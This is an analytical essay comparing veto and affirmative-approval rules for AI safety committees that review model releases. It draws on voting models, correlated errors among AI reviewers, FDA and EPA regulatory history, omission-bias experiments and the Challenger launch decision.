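A committee worried about a weak veto could require fewer objections to block a release instead of switching to approval. If each member responds with probability 0.6, a veto needing two objections releases 21% of dangerous models and 97% of safe ones. When a wrongful release is 40 times as bad as a wrongful hold, this rule has less than half the expected loss of either approval by three or a veto by three. If any one member can veto, the committee releases 3.8% of dangerous models and 73% of safe ones. Approval by three is better than this one-member veto only if a wrongful release is more than about 330 times as bad as a wrongful hold.

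These results depend heavily on how often members respond. If each member responds with probability 0.3, the one-member veto releases 25% of dangerous models, while approval by three releases only 0.2%. But approval by three also releases only 13% of safe models.

Sah and Stiglitz showed that a committee should require more votes in favour when bad projects are more common or cause larger losses. Requiring unanimity, or accepting on a single vote, is rarely the best choice. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, found that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient.

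### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

A committee corrects individual errors only if its members make different ones. Five reviewers who read the same flawed test report may all miss the same danger. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, represent each reviewer's judgment as a mixture of a component that everyone shares and a component of their own. In a very large committee the individual components cancel out, but the shared one remains. If each reviewer is right with probability *p* and the correlation between their judgments is *ρ*, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

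Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For reviewers who are right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, this is about 14%, however many of them vote. A committee of five would release about 16% of dangerous models, against 5.8% if their errors were independent.

Li and Hai measured correlations of about 0.6 between AI models from different families. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, such as judging whether a program was correct. Asking the same model repeatedly was nearly useless, because the correlation between its answers was close to 1 and a majority of three answers was hardly better than a single answer. We can't infer from this how closely human experts agree, but it suggests that a safety body using several AI reviewers shouldn't treat them as independent.

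In Li and Hai's tests, most of the improvement over simple majority voting came from choosing a threshold based on how much harm each kind of error would do. This reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale, even when they calculated the threshold as if members' errors were independent. Accounting for correlation reduced it further, to 50.77. A model that assumes independence can therefore help a committee choose a threshold, even though it overstates the committee's accuracy.

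Members may also be absent together, for example when a review falls during a holiday. If all five respond 60% of the time and none respond the other 40%, approval releases 3.5% of dangerous models and 59% of safe ones. The veto releases 43% of dangerous models and 99.5% of safe ones. The veto is somewhat less dangerous than in the original example, and the break-even ratio rises from 40 to 49.

### Evidence that comes from the developer

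The model treats each reviewer's accuracy as fixed, but reviewers get much of their evidence from the developer. In *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, Akkar (2025) analyses a committee that deals with a lobbyist who wants a policy enacted whether it is good or bad. The lobbyist chooses a test and publishes the result. Committee members can then investigate further at their own expense before voting. Akkar proves that the best rule lets the most demanding member decide alone. No other rule enacts more good policies, blocks more bad ones or requires less investigation from the members.

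The reason is that the lobbyist has to satisfy whoever decides. Suppose that 98% of candidate models are safe and that the deciding member wants to be 99% sure. The developer's ideal test would pass every safe model and as many dangerous ones as possible, while leaving the member 99% sure of any model that passed. That test would pass almost half of the dangerous models. A member who wants to be 99.9% sure would force the developer to use a test that passes only about 5% of dangerous models. If the member needs to be only 97% sure, the developer needn't provide a test, because an untested model is already 98% likely to be safe.

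This favours rules under which the developer has to convince the member who is hardest to convince, such as unanimous approval or a one-member veto. Under a veto needing three objections, the developer has to convince only three of the five members, and any member who stays silent counts as convinced.

Akkar's result depends on the generous assumption that the lobbyist publishes the test result even if it is bad. A developer that can run several tests and report only the best result would not need to persuade anyone honestly. A demanding member would then need independent access to the model, or at least a complete list of the tests the developer ran.

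### Voting to offset other members' votes

Members may vote less cautiously when a release requires everyone's approval, so a unanimity rule may not be the safest way to prevent wrongful releases. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) made this argument about juries in *Convicting the Innocent*. They showed that requiring unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions as well as many wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may convict innocent people more often.

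Suppose three members must all approve a model, each has private evidence that is right two times in three, and safe and dangerous models are equally common. If one member's evidence suggests danger, that member's vote changes the outcome only if the other two vote yes. If those two are following their own evidence, two pieces of evidence favour release and one opposes it, so the model is probably safe and the doubtful member should vote yes too. But if every member reasons this way, a yes vote no longer shows what that member's evidence suggested. The problem is smaller under majority rule, because a member's vote decides the result only when the others are evenly split.

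Sah and Stiglitz had reached a related conclusion in 1985. They found that reviewers in a hierarchy set a lower standard than those in a polyarchy because each knows that another reviewer also checks the project. Their simple result that a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects therefore may not hold once reviewers adjust to the rule.

Laboratory evidence supports the prediction about individuals better than the prediction about groups. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions under majority rule or unanimity, with or without discussion. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence. Yet unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. The experiment suggests that some members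 of a safety committee would vote strategically, but it doesn't justify assuming that requiring unanimity would increase wrongful releases.

Discussion may reduce the problem, since members can share their evidence before they vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* defended unanimity partly on this ground. According to *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016), this defence works only if members have very similar preferences. A member who fears a disaster and one who fears losing to a rival might not trust each other's account of the evidence. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reports that Feddersen also came to doubt that unanimity encourages discussion as much as some people had thought.

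Bouton and colleagues propose letting each member approve, vote against, or veto. A measure passes if a majority approves and nobody vetoes it, so a member with mild doubts can vote against it without blocking it alone. In their example, there are three members, and each member's evidence is right two times in three. Under unanimity, the group makes the decision supported by the combined evidence about 88% of the time. With the three options, it can do so every time, provided the members share the same aims and save the veto for strong objections. A safety committee could adopt this rule, but if it requires a majority of the full membership, members who don't vote will still hold back safe models.

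### Mistakes that can be reversed

The example stops at the deadline, but members who missed it may still review the model later. Under affirmative approval, the 43% of safe models that the committee failed to clear are still waiting. If the absent members eventually vote, the committee will release 99.1% of safe models and 5.8% of dangerous ones, the same as with full participation, so their silence will mostly have caused delay.

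Delay can still be harmful. Sah and Stiglitz noted that waiting makes a project less valuable, and that competitors may act first, as in a patent race. A developer that loses customers to a rival may not win them back when the committee eventually approves the release. But the committee can at least change its decision about the model itself.

Under the veto, 54% of dangerous models are already in use at the deadline. If the developer runs a model on its own computers, it can still withdraw access in response to late objections, and the share of dangerous models in use would fall towards 5.8%. Withdrawal doesn't undo what users have already done, such as stealing data or learning how to make a weapon, but it limits the harm to the period before the committee acted.

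If the developer has published the model's parameters, the committee can't recall the copies by objecting later. The harm from a wrongful release then includes any harm people do with those copies for as long as they remain useful, while the harm from a wrongful hold stops growing when the committee approves the model. The developer's release plan can therefore move the ratio of these harms across the break-even ratio and change which of the two rules is better, even if the members and error rates stay the same.

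## What happened when drug and chemical regulators switched from veto to approval?

The US Congress switched new drugs from a veto system to an approval system in 1962, and did the same for new industrial chemicals in 2016. Far fewer new drugs reached the market afterwards, and reviews of new chemicals now usually miss their deadline. Both laws also made other changes, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from the switch itself. Human trials of new drugs still run under a veto, which the regulator used on about one application in eleven in 2013.

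| Product | Earlier rule | Later rule | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 1938: sale could begin after 60 days unless the FDA acted | 1962: sale must wait for the FDA's approval | Companies had to prove that a drug worked, and the FDA gained control over human trials |
| New chemicals | 1976: manufacture could begin after 90 days unless the regulator acted | 2016: manufacture must wait for a finding on risk | The regulator also had to review chemicals already in use, against deadlines |
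| Human trials of drugs | A trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold | No switch | |

### A drug law with a 60-day clock

Under a 1938 US law, a company that wanted to sell a new drug had to submit its safety tests, list of ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government postponed that date in writing, to no more than 180 days after filing, or refused the application after offering the company a hearing.

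The FDA could refuse an application without proving that the drug was dangerous, either because the company's tests "do not show that such drug is safe" or because the agency had too little information to tell. Once an application took effect, the burden of proof shifted to the government, which could suspend the drug for safety reasons only if it found that new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe. So if the FDA missed the deadline, the company could start selling the drug and the agency needed stronger evidence to stop it.

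### How thalidomide stayed off the market

In September 1960 the FDA gave Frances Kelsey, one of its newest medical officers, the drug company Merrell's application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill that had been on sale in Europe for about three years. Her supervisors expected an easy case. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that only 12 or 13 medical officers reviewed new drugs at the time, some of them half-time. A chemist and a pharmacologist, each in a separate department, reviewed the application with her. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), the three found it "incomplete in many respects".

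Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes how a friend, Barbara Moulton, advised Kelsey that she didn't have to approve or reject the drug, because she could call the application incomplete. The company then had to supply what was missing and resubmit, which gave the FDA a new 60-day deadline.

Kelsey first objected to the clinical evidence. Merrell had sent reports from about 30 doctors, but many of the reports read more like testimonials than studies. Early in 1961 she saw a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety, and then for evidence about the drug's effects in pregnancy. She reasoned that a drug that harmed adults within a few months might harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. Merrell offered to put a warning on the label but had no adequate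 study. On 30 November 1961 it told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug, which doctors had linked to severe birth defects. Merrell withdrew its own application in March 1962, 18 months after filing it.

The veto worked because someone read the file and kept objecting. FDA staff got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day of every application, and Kelsey had heard of one drug that was approved automatically because nobody acted in time. If the law had required affirmative approval, the same lapse would only have delayed the drug.

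It is less clear that an approval rule would have protected Americans if the news from Germany had come later. The Cato Institute (2024) argues that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the news broke and might well have approved it. It cites two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who thought the drug would have passed even under the 1962 law. Laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the damage, and a typical application might have covered too few newborns to expose it. If they are right, delay protected Americans by giving the evidence from Europe time to arrive. Both rules can produce delay, but under a veto a reviewer has to keep finding grounds for it.

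Thalidomide still reached some Americans because the 1938 law exempted drugs that doctors were only investigating. Merrell supplied the pills to more than 1,000 doctors under this exemption. It told some of them that the drug would soon go on sale and that they did not need to keep careful records. The FDA learned how widely Merrell had distributed the drug only after the company withdrew its application. The agency linked ten cases of limb defects to these supplies, and at least seven more to pills that people had obtained overseas. A stricter rule for sales alone would not have prevented those ten cases. Microsoft exploited a similar gap in its early test of GPT-4 in India.

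### What changed in 1962

Congress had argued over drug reform for years, but the thalidomide story ended the deadlock within months. Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, nobody may sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The agency has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. If it misses that deadline, the drug still can't be sold. In *50 Years Ago*, an FDA account of the law, Clarke calls the new requirement an "affirmative decision".

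The amendments also raised the standard of evidence by requiring companies to show, through well-controlled studies, that their drugs had the effects they claimed for them. They set new conditions for testing drugs on people as well. A company could be required to send the FDA the results of animal tests first, and doctors had to get patients' consent in most cases.

Congress also made mistakes easier to correct. The FDA could withdraw an approved drug without proving it was unsafe if new evidence left it "not shown to be safe". If a drug posed an imminent hazard, the government could suspend it at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

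### Did approval reduce the number of new drugs?

The best-known estimate of the law's harm comes from *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, by the economist Peltzman (1973). He counted "new chemical entities", drugs based on a single compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61%.

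To find out how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without it, using the equation

n = a + bX + cP − kN

where *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* measures prescriptions sold, *P* measures spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of new drugs that companies had already introduced. Both *X* and *P* are logarithms of averages centred two years earlier, because a drug took about two years to develop. The idea is that companies want more drugs when the market is bigger, and add fewer when they have already filled it. Peltzman fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962 and then projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, some 25 more than companies actually introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

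Losing these drugs would have done little harm if most of them didn't work. Peltzman tested this by looking at how demand changed over time. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for the drugs of that period should have held up less well, as doctors gained experience with them, than demand for drugs approved under the new law. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from missing useful drugs than they saved on useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. This calculation omits any disasters the law prevented, because Peltzman treated safety in a separate study. For an AI safety body, preventing disasters is the main reason to accept the losses an approval rule causes.

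Critics have questioned whether the law caused the whole decline. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. The later average of 16 is about 40% below 27. Peltzman's equation treats the earlier drop as part of a cycle and predicts a recovery that never came. But it is based on only 15 yearly observations and doesn't account for how hard it was to discover new drugs.

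Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman's estimate of the 1962 law's effect also includes the effects of any other change around that time. Companies may have run short of promising compounds after a decade of rapid discovery. Better science made safety testing more expensive, and companies might have adopted the new tests without being required to. Thalidomide also frightened doctors and drug makers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", this fear would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs.

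Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate these explanations. British companies faced the same scientific limits and fear after thalidomide. Britain began reviewing drugs for safety before sale in 1963 but didn't require formal proof that they worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs that companies discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without American regulation, that regulation roughly halved the productivity of American research.

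Their more detailed estimates are similar. They found that tighter regulation multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3 in the decade after the amendments, which was more than a third of the total increase. They think this is probably too low, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the American law would have raised their costs too. Their study suggests that the amendments had a large effect but don't explain the whole decline.

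Neither study separates the effect of the approval rule from that of the requirement to prove that a drug works, which Congress introduced in the same law, but approval times give a hint. In Grabowski and colleagues' rough data, a successful application took about seven months before the amendments, although the legal default was 60 days. The FDA was evidently using its "incomplete" letters to make many companies wait, so the old veto already worked much like an approval rule. After 1967 the average approval time was about 27 months.

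Some of that increase probably came from the extra evidence required. Kelsey remembered the thalidomide application as four volumes, each the size of a big-city phone book, whereas later applications ran to 150 or 200. Removing the 60-day default may have mattered less than requiring so much more evidence. The cost of producing that evidence may also have favoured big companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinationals.

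### Industrial chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers industrial chemicals, such as solvents and the ingredients of plastics. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical. If the EPA did nothing in that time, the company could go ahead.

This was notify-and-wait, as the 1938 drug law had been, but the EPA had a weaker right to object. A notice described the chemical's structure and expected uses, and the company did not have to run safety tests for it. Kelsey could hold up a drug simply because its application contained too little information. To stop a chemical for lack of information, the EPA also had to find that it might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies would produce it in large quantities and expose many people or the environment to it. The agency had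 to propose an order at least 45 days before the review period ended, which left it only half of a 90-day review to decide.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the results for years. GAO's *EPA Is Slow To Carry Out Its Responsibility To Control Harmful Chemicals* (1980) found that many manufacturers weren't submitting the data the EPA needed to assess risk. GAO (1984) reported that the agency often judged chemicals knowing little about their toxicity. By the time GAO published *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), the EPA had reviewed about 10,000 new chemicals. GAO found these reviews timely but concluded that the process did not ensure a full assessment of a chemical's risks before it went on the market.

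Under a rule of this kind, the review ends at the deadline, so an agency can always finish on time by letting every chemical through.

Since 2016, the EPA has had to make a formal finding on a new chemical before anyone may manufacture it. The agency still has 90 days, but if it is late, the chemical now has to wait. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the EPA has missed most of its deadlines since the change. Of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022, it typically finished fewer than 10% within the initial 90 days. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade group, later counted 28 on-time reviews out of 399, according to Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*. The council also says that a review can take a year or longer.

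The EPA blames its review delays on a lack of money and staff, and its inspector general also found too few people to do the reviews on time. Kyla Bennett of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers, told Chemical Processing that 36 scientists were handling all the requests and that some of the scientists received little more than a chemical's name and the abstract of one industry study. Manufacturers put more of the blame on how the EPA runs its reviews. Borst (2025) reports in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* that the GAO agreed with them and faulted the lack of a standard process. One manufacturer told the auditors that it didn't know what information to submit because the EPA's guidance dated from 1997, according to Manufacturing Dive.

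These explanations are compatible. A small staff will fall further behind if companies send poor information, and companies are more likely to do so if nobody has told them what is needed. The 2016 law also gave the EPA more work. The GAO noted in 2019 that the agency now had to evaluate chemicals already in use, under separate deadlines, as well as make a finding on every new one. Some of the backlog would therefore have built up even if companies could still have gone ahead when the EPA didn't object in time.

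It is harder to say whether the new rule stops dangerous chemicals more often. The GAO's figures on missed deadlines measure speed, not the quality of the decisions. In 1994 the GAO found that the EPA had issued regulations to control only nine chemicals in almost 18 years, but that total leaves out orders that covered a single company's new chemical. A useful comparison would need the share of new chemicals that the EPA restricted or refused under each law. Even this could mislead, because a company that expects a restriction may withdraw its notice or never file one.

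### A veto that the regulator uses

The FDA uses a veto for human trials, which come before an application to sell a drug. A company sends the agency its laboratory and animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The company may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold".

In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first applications for trials and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the 30 days. The most common reason was manufacturing and quality problems. More than half of those trials went ahead within a year. The British Parliament, by contrast, almost never uses its veto over ministers' regulations. One difference is that the FDA pays reviewers to examine every application.

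The hold rate has varied widely under the same rule. The FDA centre that handles biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies, held 26% of trial applications in fiscal 2021, 22% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 8.4% in the first three quarters of 2024 (RAPS's *Convergence*, 2024). An official at the centre credited earlier meetings with companies, new internal procedures and better staff training. If that is right, companies were fixing problems before they applied, or reviewers were settling them without a formal hold.

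The figures understate the veto's influence because FDA rules require staff to try to resolve a problem with the company before ordering a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. A company that is days from starting a trial has good reason to cooperate. Two members of Congress nonetheless complained about holds on cell and gene therapies, saying that discussion might have settled some of the issues, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023).

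A trial can start if the FDA doesn't object to the company's first application, but once the agency has imposed a hold, the trial can't resume until the agency agrees. The company has to answer every objection in writing, and the FDA takes up to 30 days to review the answers. An AI developer could copy this by turning a safety committee's veto into a right of approval for a model once the committee first objects to it.

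A high hold rate shows that reviewers intervene often, but not that they hold the right trials. Some of the 1,285 trials that began on time in 2013 may have deserved a hold, and some of the 125 that were held may not have.

### Applying this to AI releases

In the previous section's arithmetic, the veto looked dangerous mainly because committee members didn't respond. At the FDA, reviewers take part in nearly all trial reviews, and they regularly object under the veto system. An AI developer has far fewer major models to review than the FDA has trials, so it could give each one the same attention, though OpenAI's part-time committee doesn't appear to have the staff for it.

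Under the approval rule, a shortage of reviewers at the EPA creates a queue, and companies complain about it. The manufacturers that the GAO interviewed wanted the agency to hire more reviewers. Under the old rule, a shortage would not have delayed them, because unexamined chemicals went through on schedule. An AI developer that needs its committee's approval likewise has a reason to pay for enough reviewers, and unlike a chemical company, it can hire them itself.

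The grounds for objecting may matter as much as the default. A safety committee with a two-week veto would be in Kelsey's position if it could object to missing evidence and restart the two weeks. If it first had to show some sign of danger, its position would be closer to the EPA's before 2016, and a developer could gain by testing less. The committee also needs to know what it may do after the deadline. The 1938 law made a drug harder to stop once it was on sale, and a notify-and-wait rule for AI could accidentally make a released model harder to withdraw if it didn't specify what evidence the committee needs.

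Thalidomide is a weaker precedent for the value of waiting. The delay helped Americans because people elsewhere were taking the drug and doctors there discovered the harm. A developer that holds back a model everywhere gets no such evidence unless a rival has released something similar. It would have to use the time for its own tests, or release the model first to a small group of users and monitor them closely.

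Drug regulators also had a clearer idea of what to ask for. After 1962 the law described the kind of study that would count as proof, and experts knew how to run one. The EPA's experience suggests that without such a standard, companies guess what to submit and reviewers have to ask again. An AI developer that adopted an approval rule without first listing the tests its committee expects could face the same delays, and might wrongly blame them on the rule.

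A developer could get cleaner evidence than either change in the law provides by keeping its tests and reviewers the same and recording when its committee reached a view on each model. Comparing those dates with the planned launch dates would show which models would have launched before the committee decided under a notify-and-wait rule, and how long an approval rule would have delayed them. The comparison would be imperfect because members may work faster when a launch depends on their answer.

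## How does each rule change what reviewers are blamed for?

Reviewers who fear blame have a reason to stay silent under either rule. Silence blocks a release when the rule requires their approval, but allows it when they only have a veto. Experiments partly support this argument. People judge harm from inaction less harshly than harm from action, and some choose inaction to avoid punishment. But a company may also blame its committee for delaying a launch, so requiring approval may encourage less caution in the committee than in a drug regulator.

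### Who answers for a mistake

Under affirmative approval, the reviewers who approve a release are named on the record. If someone later uses the model in an attack, investigators will ask what those reviewers knew. If reviewers hold back a safe model, the people harmed might include patients who would have received a treatment sooner if researchers had been able to use the model. Nobody can identify these patients, and they don't know what they have lost. A reviewer who fears blame therefore has a reason to withhold approval or keep asking for more tests.

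Under a veto, the release needs no signature from the committee. After a disaster, each silent member can point out that the others were silent too and that the developer made the decision. A member who objects is much easier to identify, because colleagues know who stopped the launch, when it was due and how much revenue was expected. If the objection prevents a disaster, the objector may be unable to prove it.

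Suppose a reviewer thinks that a model is dangerous with probability *p*, and expects blame *R* for letting out a dangerous model and blame *H* for holding back a safe one. A reviewer who cares only about blame will want to hold the model when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means when

p > H ÷ (H + R)

If a wrongful release does 40 times as much harm as a wrongful hold, someone weighing only those harms would hold back any model with more than about a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. Suppose a reviewer weighs only blame instead, and approving a dangerous model brings 99 times as much blame as holding back a safe one. The threshold falls to 1%, and the reviewer holds back some models that should be released. If staying silent under a veto rule spreads the blame so widely that the ratio is only four to one, the threshold rises to 20%, and the reviewer lets through models that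 are far too risky. These ratios are invented, and most reviewers also want to do the job well, but fear of blame can clearly make reviewers too cautious under an approval rule and too lax under a veto.

Hindsight makes the difference larger. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to students and told them how each turned out. The students rated the same decision as worse when it ended badly, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known. A wrongful release can produce a visible bad outcome for people to judge, which a wrongful hold usually does not.

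### Harm from doing nothing

Omission bias is a tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to equal or smaller harm caused by action. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children itself. Someone who only wanted to minimise deaths would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. In one experiment, 20 participants would accept, on average, up to about 5.5 deaths per 10,000 when deciding for their own child, and 5.75 when deciding whether to support a law requiring vaccination.

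In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) tested moral judgments as well as choices. They told 57 students about a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he stays silent while the opponent orders it. The player wants the same result in both, but 65% of the students rated silence as less immoral. In a second story, about a witness who could either lie to the police or say nothing, 68% rated silence as less immoral than lying.

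In another of their experiments, 48 students considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment with a 15% chance of causing it. They rated the options from the viewpoint of a doctor, a patient and a public health official. In 13% of comparisons, they preferred doing nothing, although it was riskier. When the researchers swapped the two risks, students preferred the riskier treatment in only 2% of comparisons. One student explained that treating carried slightly less risk "but the blame would be yours" if it went wrong.

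Most of the choices in that experiment therefore showed no bias. Ritov and Baron made the same point about their own participants, but added that a substantial minority can still influence public policy. Similarly, one or two reluctant members may decide the result in a committee.

The finding about moral judgments has held up fairly well. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. They again rated harmful action as more immoral than harmful inaction, by a little under half a standard deviation. However, they thought the person in the story would regret inaction more, the opposite of what earlier research on regret had found. A meta-analysis of 21 samples, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, found an average effect of similar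 size, but with a wide margin of error and some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions.

The evidence on decisions is also more disputed. Connolly and Reb challenged the vaccine research in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*. According to Jamison and colleagues, one of their objections was that participants had to balance a series of numerical risks, when a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would have been a better test. A later study, *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, found no effect of either bias on how people take in and remember information about vaccines.

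People with clear responsibility for others may also be less prone to the bias. *Social roles and the moral judgment of acts and omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments in which the gap between judgments of acts and omissions was smaller when the person in the story had a high-responsibility role. Scientific American describes an online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% risk of death and a vaccine with a 5% risk. Those playing a parent, a doctor or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves.

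A safety committee member has such a role, so experiments on students may exaggerate the problem. But members might feel less responsible if they have only a veto, because they may see the release as the chief executive's decision. That is hard to do when the release needs their approval.

### Letting the clock run out

An experiment in *The Omission Strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) closely resembles notify-and-wait. One participant, the owner, had a dollar. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to choose between taking 10 cents and taking 90. If the taker let the time run out, the computer gave the taker 85 cents and destroyed the rest. Letting the time run out therefore left the taker five cents worse off, and the owner ten cents worse off, than if the taker had openly taken 90 cents.

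When nobody could punish them, 28% of takers let the time run out. When a third person could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker's money, 51% let it run out. In a second experiment, which added the option of an equal split, the share rose from 21% without possible punishment to 49% with it.

In the first experiment, people who took the money silently were punished less than those who took it openly. The third person deducted an average of 14.4 cents for running out the clock and 20.8 cents for taking 90 cents, which left a silent taker with about 70.6 cents and an open one with 69.2. The owners, who had lost the money, didn't judge silence to be significantly less wrong than taking it openly. If the same holds for AI, an inquiry might excuse a committee member's silence more readily than the victims would.

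The stakes were tiny, and the takers were trying to gain money, which most silent committee members are not. Still, the experiment shows that adding a threat of punishment can increase silence. A company that responded to a bad release by punishing objections and approvals more severely, while leaving silence unpunished, could weaken its veto.

### Are drug reviewers too cautious?

Critics of the FDA have long applied the blame argument to drug approval. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says that newspapers write about people killed by a bad drug, while those who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, also says that fear of blame has made the agency too cautious.

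*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) tests whether the usual standard of evidence is too strict. Under the conventional threshold of 2.5%, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. A stricter threshold keeps out more ineffective drugs but also rejects more effective ones. The paper uses data on the harm each disease does in the United States to find the threshold with the lowest expected harm from both kinds of error.

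In the working-paper version, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, assuming no treatment existed. Patients with a disease that deadly have little to lose from a drug that may not work. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2%, so the usual standard was too lax.

If fear of blame made regulators too strict across the board, the standard would be too strict for both diseases. The results fit better with a convention that takes too little account of how deadly a disease is. Blame might still help keep the convention in place, because a reviewer who applies the usual 2.5% doesn't have to defend a personal choice of threshold. The calculation can't settle this because it doesn't measure reviewers' motives. FDA reviewers can also use their judgment and don't approve drugs on this threshold alone.

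In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues more broadly that the FDA's power depends on its reputation with several audiences, including Congress, doctors, scientists, drug companies and patients. Approving a drug that later proves dangerous damages that reputation, and withdrawing the drug doesn't fully repair it. But delay can damage it too if the people waiting are organised and visible. By October 1988, when AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs, the people harmed by delay were identifiable and could speak to reporters, and the agency came under heavy pressure to speed up.

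Frances Kelsey's case shows how a reviewer can earn credit for a hold. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962, after birth defects in other countries had shown what her objections to thalidomide prevented. If every country had refused the drug, she might have been remembered as the official who delayed a useful sleeping pill.

### The night before Challenger

NASA required approval for shuttle launches in January 1986. Contractors had to certify in writing that their equipment was ready, and managers reviewed the certificates at several levels. On 9 January, Joseph Kilminster signed for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the certificate left out the damage that earlier flights had done to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints.

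On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past them. In a teleconference that evening, the engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, and Kilminster told NASA he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior NASA official, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch over its objection. Thiokol could have stopped the launch by maintaining its objection.

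NASA's managers pressed for proof. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, admitted he couldn't quantify the danger, and someone pointed out that another flight had leaked at 75°F (24°C). Larry Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

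Thiokol's staff left the call for a planned five-minute discussion that lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and four managers decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend the launch.

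Lund later testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He and Boisjoly said that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved the seals would fail, because five of them held even on Challenger.

When Thiokol rejoined the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. The Online Ethics Center lists Thiokol's director of engineering design among those who stayed silent, although he had received a copy of Boisjoly's warning memo six months earlier. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Thiokol faxed it. Mulloy didn't mention the dispute to the officials above him who made the final launch decision. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

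Fear of blame did make one person more cautious. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told NASA managers that he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had told them to go ahead. But other people made the decision, and most of those with doubts could keep quiet without signing anything.

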